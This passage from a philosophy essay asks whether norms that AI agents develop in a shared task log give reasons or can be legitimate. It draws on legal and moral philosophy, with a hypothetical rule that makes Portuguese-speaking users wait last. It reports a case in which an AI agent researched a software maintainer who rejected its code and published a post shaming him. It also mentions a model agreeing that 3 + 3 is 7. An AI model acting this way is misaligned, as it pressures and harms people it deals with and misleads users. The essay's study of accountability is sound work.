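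His point about consequences is stronger. If the session that abandoned the six jobs has ended, a new session under the same name inherits its bad score, and it is hard to say that anyone has suffered for the earlier failures. A name can carry a score across sessions, just as a firm keeps its reputation when its staff change. But a firm's owners and employees have something to lose when customers stop trusting it, and there may be nobody behind the name "agent 3" who does.

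### What each side predicts

Some of these disagreements have observable consequences. An agent that only predicts trouble, one with a fixed habit of avoiding named jobs and one that takes the group's rule as a reason should respond differently to changes in the task log:

| Change | Predicts trouble | Has a fixed habit | Takes the rule as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and refusals stop | Takes claimed jobs when it gains by doing so | Leaves them | Leaves them |
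| Agent 3 lets agent 7 take job 14 | Takes it if useful | Leaves it | Takes it if useful |
| The group decides that a claim lapses after an hour | Takes lapsed jobs if nobody will object | Leaves them | Treats them as free |
| Agent 5 takes agent 3's job, at no cost to agent 7 | Ignores it | Ignores it | Is disposed to object |

No single row is decisive. An objection to agent 5, like any complaint in the log, could be a trained habit. The third row is more informative if the group adopts a rule unlike anything in human project records, such as one under which a claim lapses whenever the holder writes the word "soon". If an agent enforced that rule on others and conceded its own breaches, a habit of respecting names on lists would be unlikely to explain its behavior. The agent might still be disposed to obey any text that looks like an instruction, and experimenters could check for that by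 adding a line that no agent in the group follows or enforces.

Those who think AI agents can take a rule as a reason should therefore expect behavior that depends on the rule's content and current status across many situations. They would have to weaken their claim if small changes in wording routinely reversed an agent's conduct when the rule and the circumstances stayed the same. Their opponents' views are harder to test against behavior. Keshet does make one testable claim, that a model may assert a duty to keep promises and later justify breaking them without any capacity to reconcile the two. An agent that noticed such a conflict in its own notes, settled it and kept to the settlement would be evidence against this claim. But his main argument is compatible with every entry in the last column, and Fenoglio rules out behavioral proof from the start. Such an argument can still be correct,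 because it concerns what acting for a reason *is*. However, anyone who relies on it can't also cite the mistakes of present models as support, since better performance wouldn't change the verdict.

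## The view that a norm in force may give no one a good reason to comply

An agent could pass every test for taking the task log's rule as a reason and still be mistaken. Men who fought duels treated an insult as a reason to risk their lives. They despised anyone who declined a challenge and would have accepted the same contempt if they had declined one, so they had a norm on both the expectation view and Hart's. It doesn't follow that an insult was ever a good reason to shoot someone. Sceptics about authority generalize from such cases, arguing that a norm can be fully in force, and its followers sincere, without anyone having a good reason to comply. This doubt applies to human and machine norms alike, so proof that AI agents have minds wouldn't remove it.

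### Correct moves and real reasons

A chess player may not castle while in check, whatever she wants. But if a gunman will shoot her unless she castles, she had better castle. The rules of chess have formal normativity, meaning they set a standard of correctness. A norm has robust normativity only if there is real reason to meet its standard. Formal normativity is easy to create. Anyone can announce that emails must contain exactly fifty words, and every email is then correct or incorrect by that standard. *Is General Jurisprudence Interesting?* (2019) accepts that law is formally normative, but adds that this is not nearly enough to make the nature of law an interesting subject.

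In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot distinguishes two uses of "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home, and then learn that he is going somewhere else, we take the advice back. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on learning that the man is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there, since the rule still applies to him. Etiquette similarly requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who considers this nonsense. But Foot thinks that such a person might be right to say he has no reason to do "what's done".

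Suppose a rule at the top of a task log forbids agents to take a job that has another agent's name on it. If agent 7 takes job 14 while agent 3's name is there, it breaks the rule, whether or not it cares. We could say that agent 7 had a "task-log reason" to leave the job alone, but this wouldn't show that it had a real reason to. Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, compares legal reasons to imaginary friends, since a child who has an imaginary friend may not have a friend.

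Foot went on to say the same of morality. Someone who sees no reason to be moral may be a villain, she argued, but he need not be inconsistent or irrational, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving his. On this view, people have reason to be just if they care about justice or about other people. An agent that was indifferent to fairness and had nothing else to gain from complying would have no reason to follow even a perfectly fair rule. Foot later abandoned this view, but her point about etiquette doesn't depend on it.

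### What a norm changes

When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers acquire a reason to buy less of it, even though she has no authority over them. They already had a reason to save money, and at the new price this gives them a reason to buy less milk. Enoch calls this triggering. In another of his examples, a pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a reason drivers already had to stop if someone starts to cross. Triggering differs from pointing out a reason that already applies, as a friend does when she warns that an argument with a colleague would upset the whole department.

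Enoch argues that laws give people reasons the way the price of milk does. One law triggers a reason to avoid a penalty, another a reason to coordinate, and a third a reason not to frustrate people's expectations. Some laws are so stupid or corrupt that they trigger no reasons. He sees no need for a single explanation of how law gives reasons, because it does so only sometimes and the reasons vary.

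Suppose job 14 takes four hours and there is a 30% chance that agent 3, listed in the log as its holder, is already doing it. The project will keep only one version. If agent 7 ignores the log and starts work, its expected waste is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours. If no agent were listed, there might be a 2% chance that one was doing the job unannounced, and the expected waste would be about five minutes. Agent 3's entry therefore raises the expected waste by a little over an hour. This gives agent 7 a reason to leave the job alone, but only because there was already a reason not to do work twice.

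The norm matters to this calculation because a name is good evidence that an agent is working only if agents usually enter their names when they start. But a monitoring tool that showed the same 30% chance would give agent 7 the same reason without any rule. And if agent 7 learns that agent 3 has crashed, the risk of duplication disappears, although agent 3 still holds the job under the rule.

Sanctions can trigger a further reason to comply. If the other agents refuse half of all work by non-holders, agent 7 may waste its time even when agent 3 isn't working. This adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.4 hours to the expected waste. The table gives the expected waste from starting job 14 in each situation.

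| What agent 7 knows about job 14 | Others accept all finished work | Others refuse half of non-holders' work |
|---|---|---|
| It has no name against it | 0.08 hours | 0.08 hours |
| Agent 3 holds it, with a 30% chance of being at work | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Agent 3 holds it but has crashed | 0 hours | 2 hours |

The two hours in the last row result only from the other agents' refusals. They give agent 7 a reason to comply, but they don't give the other agents a reason to refuse its work, because refusing throws away a finished job that nobody else was doing. All the agents could therefore have a reason to comply with a practice even if none of them had a reason to want it.

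Other reasons can also outweigh triggered reasons. Suppose the others accept all finished work, but leaving an abandoned job alone causes delays as bad as losing two hours of work. Leaving job 14 alone then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 hours, slightly more than the 1.2 hours it saves. If agent 7 can find out in five minutes whether agent 3 is still running, it should do that first. If the agents also need a rule they can rely on in awkward cases, the rule triggers a further reason to comply, which may be strong or weak.

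### An unfair log

Suppose the agents also start following a second rule, that no agent claims a job from a user who writes in Portuguese until no other jobs are left in the queue. Perhaps a few early agents put off these jobs because they found them slow, and later agents copied the habit. The Portuguese speakers wait days longer than everyone else, and nobody has told them why.

The names in the file are as informative as before. If agent 3 holds a job, agent 7 still wastes an expected 1.2 hours by starting it, whoever sent the job. If the other agents always refuse work done out of turn, agent 7 also has a reason to follow the unfair order. In that case, even an agent that cared only about these users might do better to wait its turn and propose a different rule in the file.

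The order is still illegitimate. It disadvantages one group for no good reason, and no one is accountable to that group for it. The agents could coordinate just as well by taking jobs in order of arrival, so the benefits of coordination support having some rule but not this one in particular. Agent 7's reason to comply is like a shopkeeper's reason to pay a gang that would otherwise break the windows.

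The strength of the reason depends on what the other agents do. If they refused out-of-turn work only one time in ten, agent 7 would waste an average of 24 minutes by doing a four-hour job out of turn. That is a small risk to take to spare someone days of waiting, so it should probably go ahead.

### Whether the rule itself is ever a reason

According to what philosophers of law call the deflationary view, a rule is never itself a reason. British drivers have reason to keep left because they need to coordinate, and the law only affects what other drivers are likely to do. In *Legal Facts and Reasons for Action*, Gur (2019) argues instead that the existence of a legal rule can be part of a reason, if complying serves some value such as social order or fair play. Similarly, we normally call rain a reason to carry an umbrella, even though it is a reason only because getting soaked is unpleasant.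 A woman asked why she bought flowers might say that she is visiting her grandmother, that flowers will please her, or that it is good to make one's grandmother happy, and each answer gives part of a single complete reason.

Both sides agree that the rule would give no reason to comply without the value it serves, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gur's way of speaking is closer to ordinary usage and lets us say that agent 3's name is a reason to leave job 14 alone. Even on Gur's usage, a rule that serves no value, such as one that protects the claims of agents known to have crashed, gives no reason to comply.

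Requests are harder to explain. Someone who asks a friend to read a mediocre draft gives the friend a reason to read it, and this seems to involve more than giving someone a reason by changing a price. Enoch calls it "robust reason-giving", where "robust" has a narrower meaning than in "robust normativity". On his analysis, the speaker intends to give the friend a reason, intends the friend to recognize that intention, and intends the reason to depend on the friend's recognizing it. If the friend reads the draft only to please the head of department, who overheard the request, then the request hasn't worked as the speaker intended. A threat, by contrast, succeeds completely even if the victim treats it as a mere warning.

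Enoch nevertheless concludes that requests are a special kind of triggering. Something has to explain why "Please read my draft" gives the friend a reason when "My draft is really cool" doesn't. The most natural explanation is that friends already have reason to do what they ask of one another, within limits. The only alternative he sees is that having a reason consists in being asked, as some religious believers think having an obligation consists in being under God's command. He finds this equally implausible for requests and for laws. One published objection is that the triggering account can't properly distinguish requests from threats.

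An order can be given with the right intentions and still not be a reason in itself to comply. Enoch borrows a case in which a brutal dictator's young son gives someone an order, and the father will attack innocent people if the person disobeys. The person has a very strong reason to obey, as the boy intended, but only because obeying prevents the attack. An agent in the task log whose complaints always set off a wave of refusals would have the same kind of power over the others.

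If Enoch is right, a custom that no one laid down can only trigger reasons, because it has no author to form the intentions that a request involves. The rule about names seems to be such a custom, since the agents were following it before any of them wrote it down. But Enoch adds that a custom can give a person the power to make effective requests or commands. So the practice of claiming jobs might put agent 3 in a position to ask the others to leave job 14 to it, and its asking might then give them a reason to do so. This would require agent 3 to have the complex intentions that Enoch describes. Without them, its message only informs the others about what is likely to happen.

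### Respect for people's commitments

Valentini (2024) rejects the deflationary view in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, because she thinks we can be obliged to follow a norm even when the usual reasons for following it are absent. Traffic rules protect people from harm, but stopping at a red light on an empty road protects no one. Tipping meets waiters' expectations, but a waiter who knows that a customer never tips doesn't expect a tip. In her most persuasive case, a camper takes a pot from outside someone else's tent, cooks lunch, washes the pot and puts it back before the owner returns. The owner has lost nothing, but the camper seems to have wronged her. Valentini assumes that property is conventional and infers that the convention must have some moral force of its own.

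She explains this force by what norms are made of. On her account, a norm exists when enough people publicly believe that everyone ought to behave in a certain way and are committed to that standard. A commitment is a robust intention, one that doesn't vanish whenever it becomes inconvenient. A visitor who takes off brand-new shoes at a Hindu temple isn't protecting the floor. She is respecting the worshippers by respecting what they are committed to. Valentini calls this agency respect and says that we owe it to people on three conditions:

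- **Authenticity:** the commitment is really theirs, and not the result of coercion or brainwashing. In her preferred version of this condition, they would not feel alienated from it on reflection.
- **Permissibility:** the commitment is morally acceptable.
- **Cost:** respecting it doesn't burden us too much.

Other considerations can still outweigh the resulting obligation. It is stronger when the commitment is central to someone's sense of who they are, as religious commitments often are.

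This fits Enoch's framework better than it might seem, because the duty to respect people's commitments exists before the norm, and the norm triggers it. Valentini's disagreement with deflationists is about whether that duty exists. A deflationist could say that the camper ignored the owner's interest in deciding who handles her things, an interest that may not depend on any convention. The temple is a better example for Valentini, because it is hard to say what a visitor in clean shoes does wrong, other than go against the worshippers' wishes.

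If AI agents have no commitments, the task log contains no norm in her sense, and agent 7 disrespects no one by taking job 14, but the 1.2 hours are unaffected. Suppose agent 7 borrows agent 3's working folder while agent 3 is idle and restores it exactly. A human could reasonably object if a colleague did this with her folder. It is hard to see what agent 3 could object to, although people who already doubt that machines have minds would think that anyway.

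If AI agents have robust intentions, it is unclear whether those intentions could be authentic. A developer's training shapes both an agent's aims and how it reflects on them, so an agent might endorse whatever it was trained to want. Valentini excludes brainwashing, but asking whether someone feels alienated on reflection won't detect brainwashing that also changed how they reflect. Human upbringing poses a milder form of the same problem.

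People's commitments could take the place of the agents' own. If the operator had set up the log and cared about how the agents used it, anyone who ignored it might be failing to respect her. But this operator has never opened the file. And no one's commitment could give moral force to the rule about Portuguese speakers, because treating them that way isn't permissible.

Another objection to Valentini's account is that it covers only one type of norm. The critic accepts her principle for rules about what people can demand of one another, such as the rule against jumping a queue, but doubts that it extends to standards of excellence, such as those for being a good president or a good researcher. People may call a president unpresidential even if he has broken no rule. Failures of this kind also provoke shame and resentment, the reactions Valentini uses to pick out the norms she wants to explain.

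If ideals also express people's commitments, as Valentini could say, then a woman might owe it to her neighbours to be a good housewife as they understand it, at least if their ideal was morally acceptable and not too burdensome. That seems wrong, whereas it doesn't seem wrong to say that she owes it to them not to jump the queue. Groups of AI agents could develop ideals too, perhaps about how thorough a good agent's notes should be.

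### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz held that some rules exclude other reasons, so he needed an account of when a rule should be treated this way. Under his service conception, someone has legitimate authority over a person if two conditions hold. The person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by using her own judgment, and getting the right answer on the matter is more important than deciding for herself. A doctor can have authority over the dose a patient takes, but not over whom the patient marries. Enoch suggests reading the service conception as an account of which standing reasons exist for an authority's commands to trigger.

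Suppose an agent comes across 100 four-hour jobs that other agents have claimed. The holders are working on 30 of them and have abandoned the other 70. Duplicating a job wastes four hours, and leaving an abandoned job alone causes a one-hour delay.

| How the agent decides | Active jobs it duplicates | Abandoned jobs it leaves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the log | 0 | 70 | 70 hours |
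| Ignores the log | 30 | 0 | 120 hours |
| Uses good judgment | 10 | 10 | 50 hours |
| Uses poor judgment | 20 | 10 | 90 hours |

By Raz's test, the log could have authority over the agent with poor judgment but not over the one with good judgment. So a single rule could bind some members of a group and not others, and it could lose its authority when a developer replaced the agents' model with a better one. An agent may not know whether its judgment is good, since poor judges often overestimate their own judgment.

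Authority can also be limited to certain questions. If the agents have reason to treat users fairly, they comply with that reason less well when they make the Portuguese speakers wait. The log might therefore have authority over who does a job but not over whose job comes first.

A norm without an author probably couldn't meet Raz's conditions. Whether people do better by following a rule than by using their own judgment doesn't depend on the rule having an author. Hikers may do better to follow a worn path than to read the map themselves, even if no one planned the path. But Raz also held that a directive must at least be presented as somebody's view of what its subjects should do. The path isn't anyone's view, so hikers can't obey it even if they rely on it.

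Raz thought custom could meet this condition, because a custom reflects what most of a population think people should do. The task log could qualify in the same way if the agents have views about how they should divide jobs. If they only repeat a habit from training, their rule is more like the path.

### Whose reasons they are

Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, disputes the common assumption that only agents can have normative reasons. He argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when there is smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close on its prey. He considers this a serious problem for theories that explain normative reasons in terms of good practical reasoning, since neither a detector nor a flytrap reasons.

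Many philosophers have assumed a much closer connection between having a reason and being able to respond to it. Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, uses the name Practicality Thesis for the claim that you have a reason to do something only if you can do it *for* that reason. He notes that several writers now dispute it. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, attributes a similar claim to Bernard Williams. If the thesis is true and AI agents can't act for reasons, as Keshet's argument implies, then agent 7 has no reason to leave job 14 alone, however much work interfering would waste. If Watkins is right, there could be a reason for agent 7 to leave the job alone even if it understood nothing.

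A sceptic could reply that "there is a reason for the detector to sound" only means that the people asleep upstairs need to wake up. This reply works less well for the flytrap, which catches food for itself. The agents in the task log seem closer to the detector. As far as anyone knows, four wasted hours don't tire or bore agent 7. But the operator pays for the computing time, and the users wait longer for their jobs. The operator therefore has a clear reason to run agents that check the log, whether or not the agents have reasons of their own.

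The agents' norms can also give reasons to users who have never heard of them. Under the unfair rule, a Portuguese speaker has reason to send her requests in English. The rule gives her this reason by changing her circumstances, as a price rise gives a shopper reason to buy less. It also gives her grounds for complaint if she finds out about it.

Third parties may have reason to want a norm that they have no reason to apply. Suppose the jobs are repairs to a free software library, and a volunteer outside the project decides which repairs to include. She benefits if the agents respect one another's claims, because she has fewer duplicates to compare. But if agents 3 and 7 both send her a repair for the same fault, she should choose the better one. Agent 3's claim to the job gives her no reason to prefer its version, unless a person would lose out if she rejected it.

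## The view that legitimate norms need someone who answers for them

The users who write in Portuguese, whose jobs the agents leave until last, have good grounds for complaint but nobody to complain to. No one decided on the rule. The early agents that began the habit have stopped running, and the operator has never opened the file. On the last of the five views, this is why the rule isn't legitimate. The argument has three premises:

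1. A norm directs people legitimately only if someone owes them a justification for it.
2. Only a responsible person can owe a justification, meaning someone whom others can ask to justify the norm, blame for it and expect to change it.
3. Some norms among AI agents have no responsible person behind them.

It follows that those norms aren't legitimate. "Person" here can include a company, or even a machine, if it can do these things. The argument doesn't require anyone to *give* the justification. A minister who refuses to explain a regulation still owes an explanation, and citizens know whom to press for it. A norm can also be illegitimate in this sense without being a bad one. The rule that the first agent to put its name against a job holds it may be sensible, and agents may have reason to follow it, even if there is nobody who can defend it.

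### Demands between people

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall considers two ways of getting a man to take his foot off someone else's. One is to point out that it hurts. Anyone who could end the pain would have a reason to, and a bystander could also point this out. The other is for the victim to demand that he move. Her demand gives him a different kind of reason, which depends on her authority to make it, and implies that he must answer to her if he refuses.

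Telling a man to move differs from shoving him because a demand appeals to his own ability to see that it is justified. Defenders of the argument can add that whoever makes the demand must have an answer if he asks what right they have to make it. On this view, something that could never answer that question can only pressure people, however politely it words its messages.

The same reasoning limits the argument. For Darwall, a demand makes sense only if its recipient can accept it and hold himself to it. If AI agents can't answer for norms, they probably can't receive demands either, so no one owes agent 7 a justification for keeping it off job 14. A rule that affected only such agents could not be illegitimate, just as a thermostat setting can't be. Legitimacy becomes an issue when the rule also governs people, such as the users who must wait their turn.

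### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody. In *On Violence* (1970), she reasoned that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left to answer for what it does. In the offices she was writing about, a persistent citizen might at least find an official willing to bend a rule or pass the complaint to a superior, but a user of the task log may not find anyone who can do either.

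Abiri (2026) points out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems already govern people when they rank posts, filter job applicants and sort claims. He warns that without justifications, identifiable authors and meaningful reconsideration, this becomes "governance by no one". But he defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that those in power use it rightfully, and people can believe this for poor reasons. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that the forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents in China. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. The Portuguese speakers might resent the order of the queue less if someone published it in a numbered rulebook, though the order would be just as unfair.

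Abiri's discussion of Meta's Oversight Board bears more directly on the moral question. Like a court, the board reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that this can make the company's use of its power more acceptable but can't justify the company having so much power over public speech. A group of AI agents could have the same problem if it set up an appeals process for disputes over who holds job 14 but there was no one people could ask why some customers always come last.

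### Responsibility gaps

The third premise draws on an idea that the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because the maker or operator can predict and control it. But a machine that learns changes as people use it. Matthias argued that its maker can then no longer predict its behavior, and so can't fairly be blamed for it. He called the result a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss, and nobody seems to be at fault.

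Some critics reply that this is just an accident, like a storm that delays a flight. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) thinks responsibility gaps are possible but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Someone who knows she can't predict a system has still chosen to switch it on.

Because norms last, someone can be responsible for letting a norm continue without being responsible for starting it. The operator of the task log may be blameless for the first day the agents put off the Portuguese speakers' jobs, since she had no reason to expect it. But if a user complains to her and she leaves the agents running as before, she is responsible for the rule continuing. Agents that develop their own habits will often create norms whose origin is nobody's fault, but someone is responsible for a norm's persistence unless everyone who could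 stop it is blamelessly unaware of it or no one can stop it.

### Who is bound by a chatbot's promise

If a woman promises to mow her neighbour's lawn and doesn't, the neighbour has a complaint against her that nobody else in the street has. Philosophers call such obligations directed, because one person owes them to another. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a special responsibility gap for these obligations. He imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that learns its owner's habits and comes with a warning in its manual that this may take a year. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Löhr argues that Amazon isn't to blame, because the device isn't defective and is still learning. If anyone broke an agreement, it was Alexa, but Alexa doesn't seem able to have obligations to anyone.

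Other philosophers, including Philip Nickel, treat a chatbot as a proxy for a person or company. Löhr accepts this when a customer buys chocolate through Alexa, since the contract is with Amazon, but he thinks it doesn't work for most of what a more sophisticated assistant tells its owner. He concludes that we must either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots or admit that they don't really promise or assert anything. He prefers the first option and thinks the second would leave us with no language for what chatbots do.

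The second option is less mysterious than he suggests. People say "the clock says six" without thinking the clock has vouched for the time, and they could learn to treat "I'll turn on the oven" as a forecast. Amazon also escapes blame in the example largely because its manual disclaims the promises its device makes, and a legislature could forbid companies from selling devices on those terms.

Orders such as "Leave job 14 alone" are harder to reinterpret because they aren't forecasts. Löhr observes that a legitimate order obliges someone without further justification, so it matters who is entitled to give one. An agent might tell a user to resubmit her request in English, although no person had authorized it to make such rules. She would learn how to get her job done sooner, but she wouldn't be under an order.

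### Whether a machine's output can be a reason for belief

Similar doubts arise about statements of fact. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from Brandom's view that an assertion is a commitment the speaker must be ready to defend. They argue that a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible for its outputs. Its outputs can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

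If a doctor repeats a program's mistaken diagnosis, "the program said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she told the patient. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they had no way to check. They argue that machines can't be responsible because responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse. People tell remorse from irritation by faces and voices, and machines don't have the right kind of body. They add that the testimony gap follows from any other explanation of why machines can't be responsible, too.

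Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems too strong for matters of fact. They agree with Brandom that if a parrot reliably squawks "red" at red things, a listener can infer that something red is nearby. Likewise, someone who checks an old thermometer in boiling water can rely on it without another person vouching for it. They could reply that she now vouches for it herself. That is fair, but she had good evidence before she took responsibility for anything. Agent 3's name in the log is evidence in the same way.

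This reply doesn't help with norms, because a good track record can show that "Job 14 is taken" is usually true but not that Portuguese speakers *ought* to wait. Raz's service conception of authority comes closest to letting a track record support an "ought", but it still requires a directive to present somebody's view of what people should do.

### Whether a person always stands behind the agents

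The most obvious reply denies the third premise. Someone trained the model, someone deployed the agents and someone pays for them. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies under existing doctrines, such as the one that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. An injured person then has someone to sue, and nobody has to decide whether the system has a mind.

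Liability ensures that someone pays, but the person who pays may be unable to explain or change the norm. List suggests making owners liable for harm from AI systems even when they did nothing wrong, as food companies sometimes are. An owner could meet her obligations under this scheme by buying insurance, without learning what rules her agents follow.

It may also be hard to find the person who answers for an agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a piece of code from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a blog post that called the decision prejudiced and tried to shame him into accepting the code. *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by the bioethicist Adam Schiavi in Undark, recounts that the human responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little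 oversight. Because the message was anonymous, Shambaugh could not hold that person to account by name.

Schiavi proposes that every agent acting in public should have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorizes what it may do, can stop it at any time and remains answerable even if it exceeds its instructions. This would make the third premise false for an agent working alone. Norms are harder to assign to one person because they exist between agents. If twenty people each contribute one agent to a shared project and the agents come to put Portuguese speakers last, none of the twenty chose the rule or can end it alone. Each can still explain why her agent follows it, and withdraw the agent if she has no good explanation. Whether that is enough depends on whether the others would listen, so the project probably also needs someone with authority over the shared rules.

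### Whether the group can answer for itself

The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List argues that in such cases we should hold the company itself responsible, as an agent distinct from its members. He gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

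- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right and wrong, and respond to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its choices.
- **Control:** it can choose between its options.

A well-organized company can meet these conditions because it has procedures for making decisions as a company, including ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can give it reasons and get reasons in return. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the conditions too, although in 2021 he thought existing systems probably didn't.

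He doesn't extend this to every group that coordinates. Workers on strike act together, but he thinks the only agents involved are the individual workers. The agents in the task log seem to be like the strikers, since they follow a common rule but can't decide anything as a group. That could change if they voted on proposed rules and appointed one agent to receive complaints. The Portuguese speakers could then make their case to the group, which could repeal the rule.

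A company's ability to answer for its norms may come entirely from its human members, who understand what a complaint is about. List replies that only the ability matters, not how the group comes to have it. If he is right, a group of AI agents could answer for its norms as long as its procedures really responded to moral reasons. But the convenience of having someone to hold responsible wouldn't show that they did. List himself warns that a hurricane doesn't become responsible for the damage it causes just because nobody else is.

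### Accountability by capacity

Experiments might be able to show whether individual AI agents could be accountable. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be accountable if it has sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms. To test for commitment, an experimenter changes the limitations the system works under and checks whether it still does as well as those limitations allow, switching strategy if necessary. He calls this capacity meta-reflection, and testing for it doesn't require finding beliefs inside the system.

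An experimenter could reduce how much text an agent can take in at once, so that it can no longer read the whole task log. An agent committed to respecting claims would search the log for the number of the job it wanted. One acting only from habit might read the first page, see no name claiming the job, and start work.

Commitments vary in strength. Fleig-Goldstein's vegans include one who eats meat when very hungry, one who holds out until starving on a desert island and one who would rather die. To compare two systems, he looks at the conditions under which each fails. One has the stronger commitment if its set of failure conditions is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that the other fails in all the same conditions and in at least one more:

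| Agent | Stops respecting claims when |
|---|---|
| A | it can't fit the whole file into its context |
| B | it can't fit the whole file into its context, or a user insists that the job is free |
| C | it has a tight deadline |

A is more committed than B. C is neither more nor less committed than either of them, because it fails under a different condition.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models have real but limited commitments. If a user told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often agree, whereas its successor GPT-4 stuck with 6. But some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized, and then drew another. He accepts that by his definition even a toaster would be committed to making toast if it ordered its own bread when it ran out. He doesn't think such weak commitments make a system responsible. A responsible system must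 also fail only for reasons that people would excuse or forgive. People would excuse a driver who missed a speed limit sign because another car was overtaking dangerously, but someone who repeatedly drives drunk should lose her license. People have yet to decide which of the unfamiliar failures of AI systems to excuse or forgive.

An accountable agent must also own up to its mistakes, and language models do not do this reliably. Fleig-Goldstein replies that an apology is sincere only if the agent has other commitments, such as a commitment to honesty.

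The more serious difficulty is that an agent can be committed to a norm without being answerable for it. It might maintain the unfair order through every change in its circumstances and never treat a user's complaint as a reason to reconsider. The argument from answerability requires a commitment to responding to people's objections. An experimenter could test for that too, by sending the agent good and bad complaints in varied wording and checking whether only the good ones change its mind.

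An agent that passed and had the power to change the rule could do two of the three things that define a responsible person, but it would remain unclear whether anyone could blame it. Fleig-Goldstein treats a persistent failure to improve as incapacity, so on his view sanctions against such a system would protect others without expressing blame. People who think blame requires the possibility of remorse, as Sparrow and Flenady do, will say the most important element is missing.

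### Accountability by conferred status

Communities already treat some things as persons without asking what they are like inside. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers on something for practical purposes. The community can confer some of these without the others, for example by making an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

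Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does some harm, there is no owner to sue. In maritime law, when a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. The researchers suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that people could find it.

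Arresting a ship works well because the owners want it back. They may come to court to defend it, and if they don't, the court can sell it to compensate the victim. Seizing an agent's money might compensate a victim too. But a Portuguese speaker who received a payment for the delay would still have no explanation of why her jobs came last, and no one to persuade that they shouldn't. Leibo and colleagues could answer that a community can also give an agent the duty to explain and revise its rules, but that wouldn't make the agent able to do so. If it couldn't, giving it the duty would only make it harder for her to complain.

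That is also the main political objection. Schiavi, in Undark, calls it "responsibility laundering" when people use an agent's personhood to claim that the agent, not they, did something. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that even describing models as "agentic" can deflect blame from companies onto the models, which may give companies an incentive to describe them that way. The danger depends on how the law assigns responsibility. An owner would gain nothing by blaming an agent if the agent's liability were added to the owner's, but if it replaced the owner's, companies would have good reason to make their agents ownerless.

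### Customs without authors

Nobody wrote the rule that English adjectives usually come before their nouns, and nobody has to justify it. The norm of queueing also has no known author. If norms like these are legitimate, it seems that either legitimate norms don't need someone who answers for them, or this requirement is much easier to meet than the argument suggests.

Defenders of the argument should choose the second explanation. When a man tells a woman to go to the back of the queue, she can ask him why, and he can point out that others have waited longer. He is answerable for enforcing the custom even though he didn't invent it. Darwall's account allows for this, because he thinks that any member of the moral community can hold others to its demands. A custom therefore has many people who answer for it, and each can help to change it. When enough women objected to titles that showed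 whether they were married, "Ms" became common without any authority repealing "Miss" and "Mrs".

This dispersed responsibility doesn't always work well. In the office where women take the minutes, each colleague can say the rule isn't hers, but she can't disown her own coldness towards a woman who declines. And if a custom expresses commitments that deserve respect, as Valentini might say a harmless one does, those commitments belong to people who can explain them.

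English common law is a more organized example. Brandom uses it as a model for norms in general, and Sparrow and Flenady use it to explain how communities decide when to rely on machines. A judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges, who may reject it, so someone answers for each change even though no one wrote the whole law. AI agents could copy this procedure by recording a reason for every new rule and letting later agents overturn it. If the agents can't answer for anything, the record won't make them answerable, but it could help a person decide later whether to keep a rule.

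### Norms that nobody can contest or repeal

The comparison with custom suggests that the lack of an author may not be what makes some AI norms objectionable. The rule that puts Portuguese speakers last could have come about, and could continue, in four ways:

| | Users can get the rule changed | Users can't get the rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone wrote the rule** | The operator chose the order herself and acts on good complaints | An engineer who has since left chose the order, and no one can now alter the software |
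| **No one wrote the rule** | The agents fell into the habit, but the operator acts on good complaints | The agents fell into the habit, and no one reads complaints |

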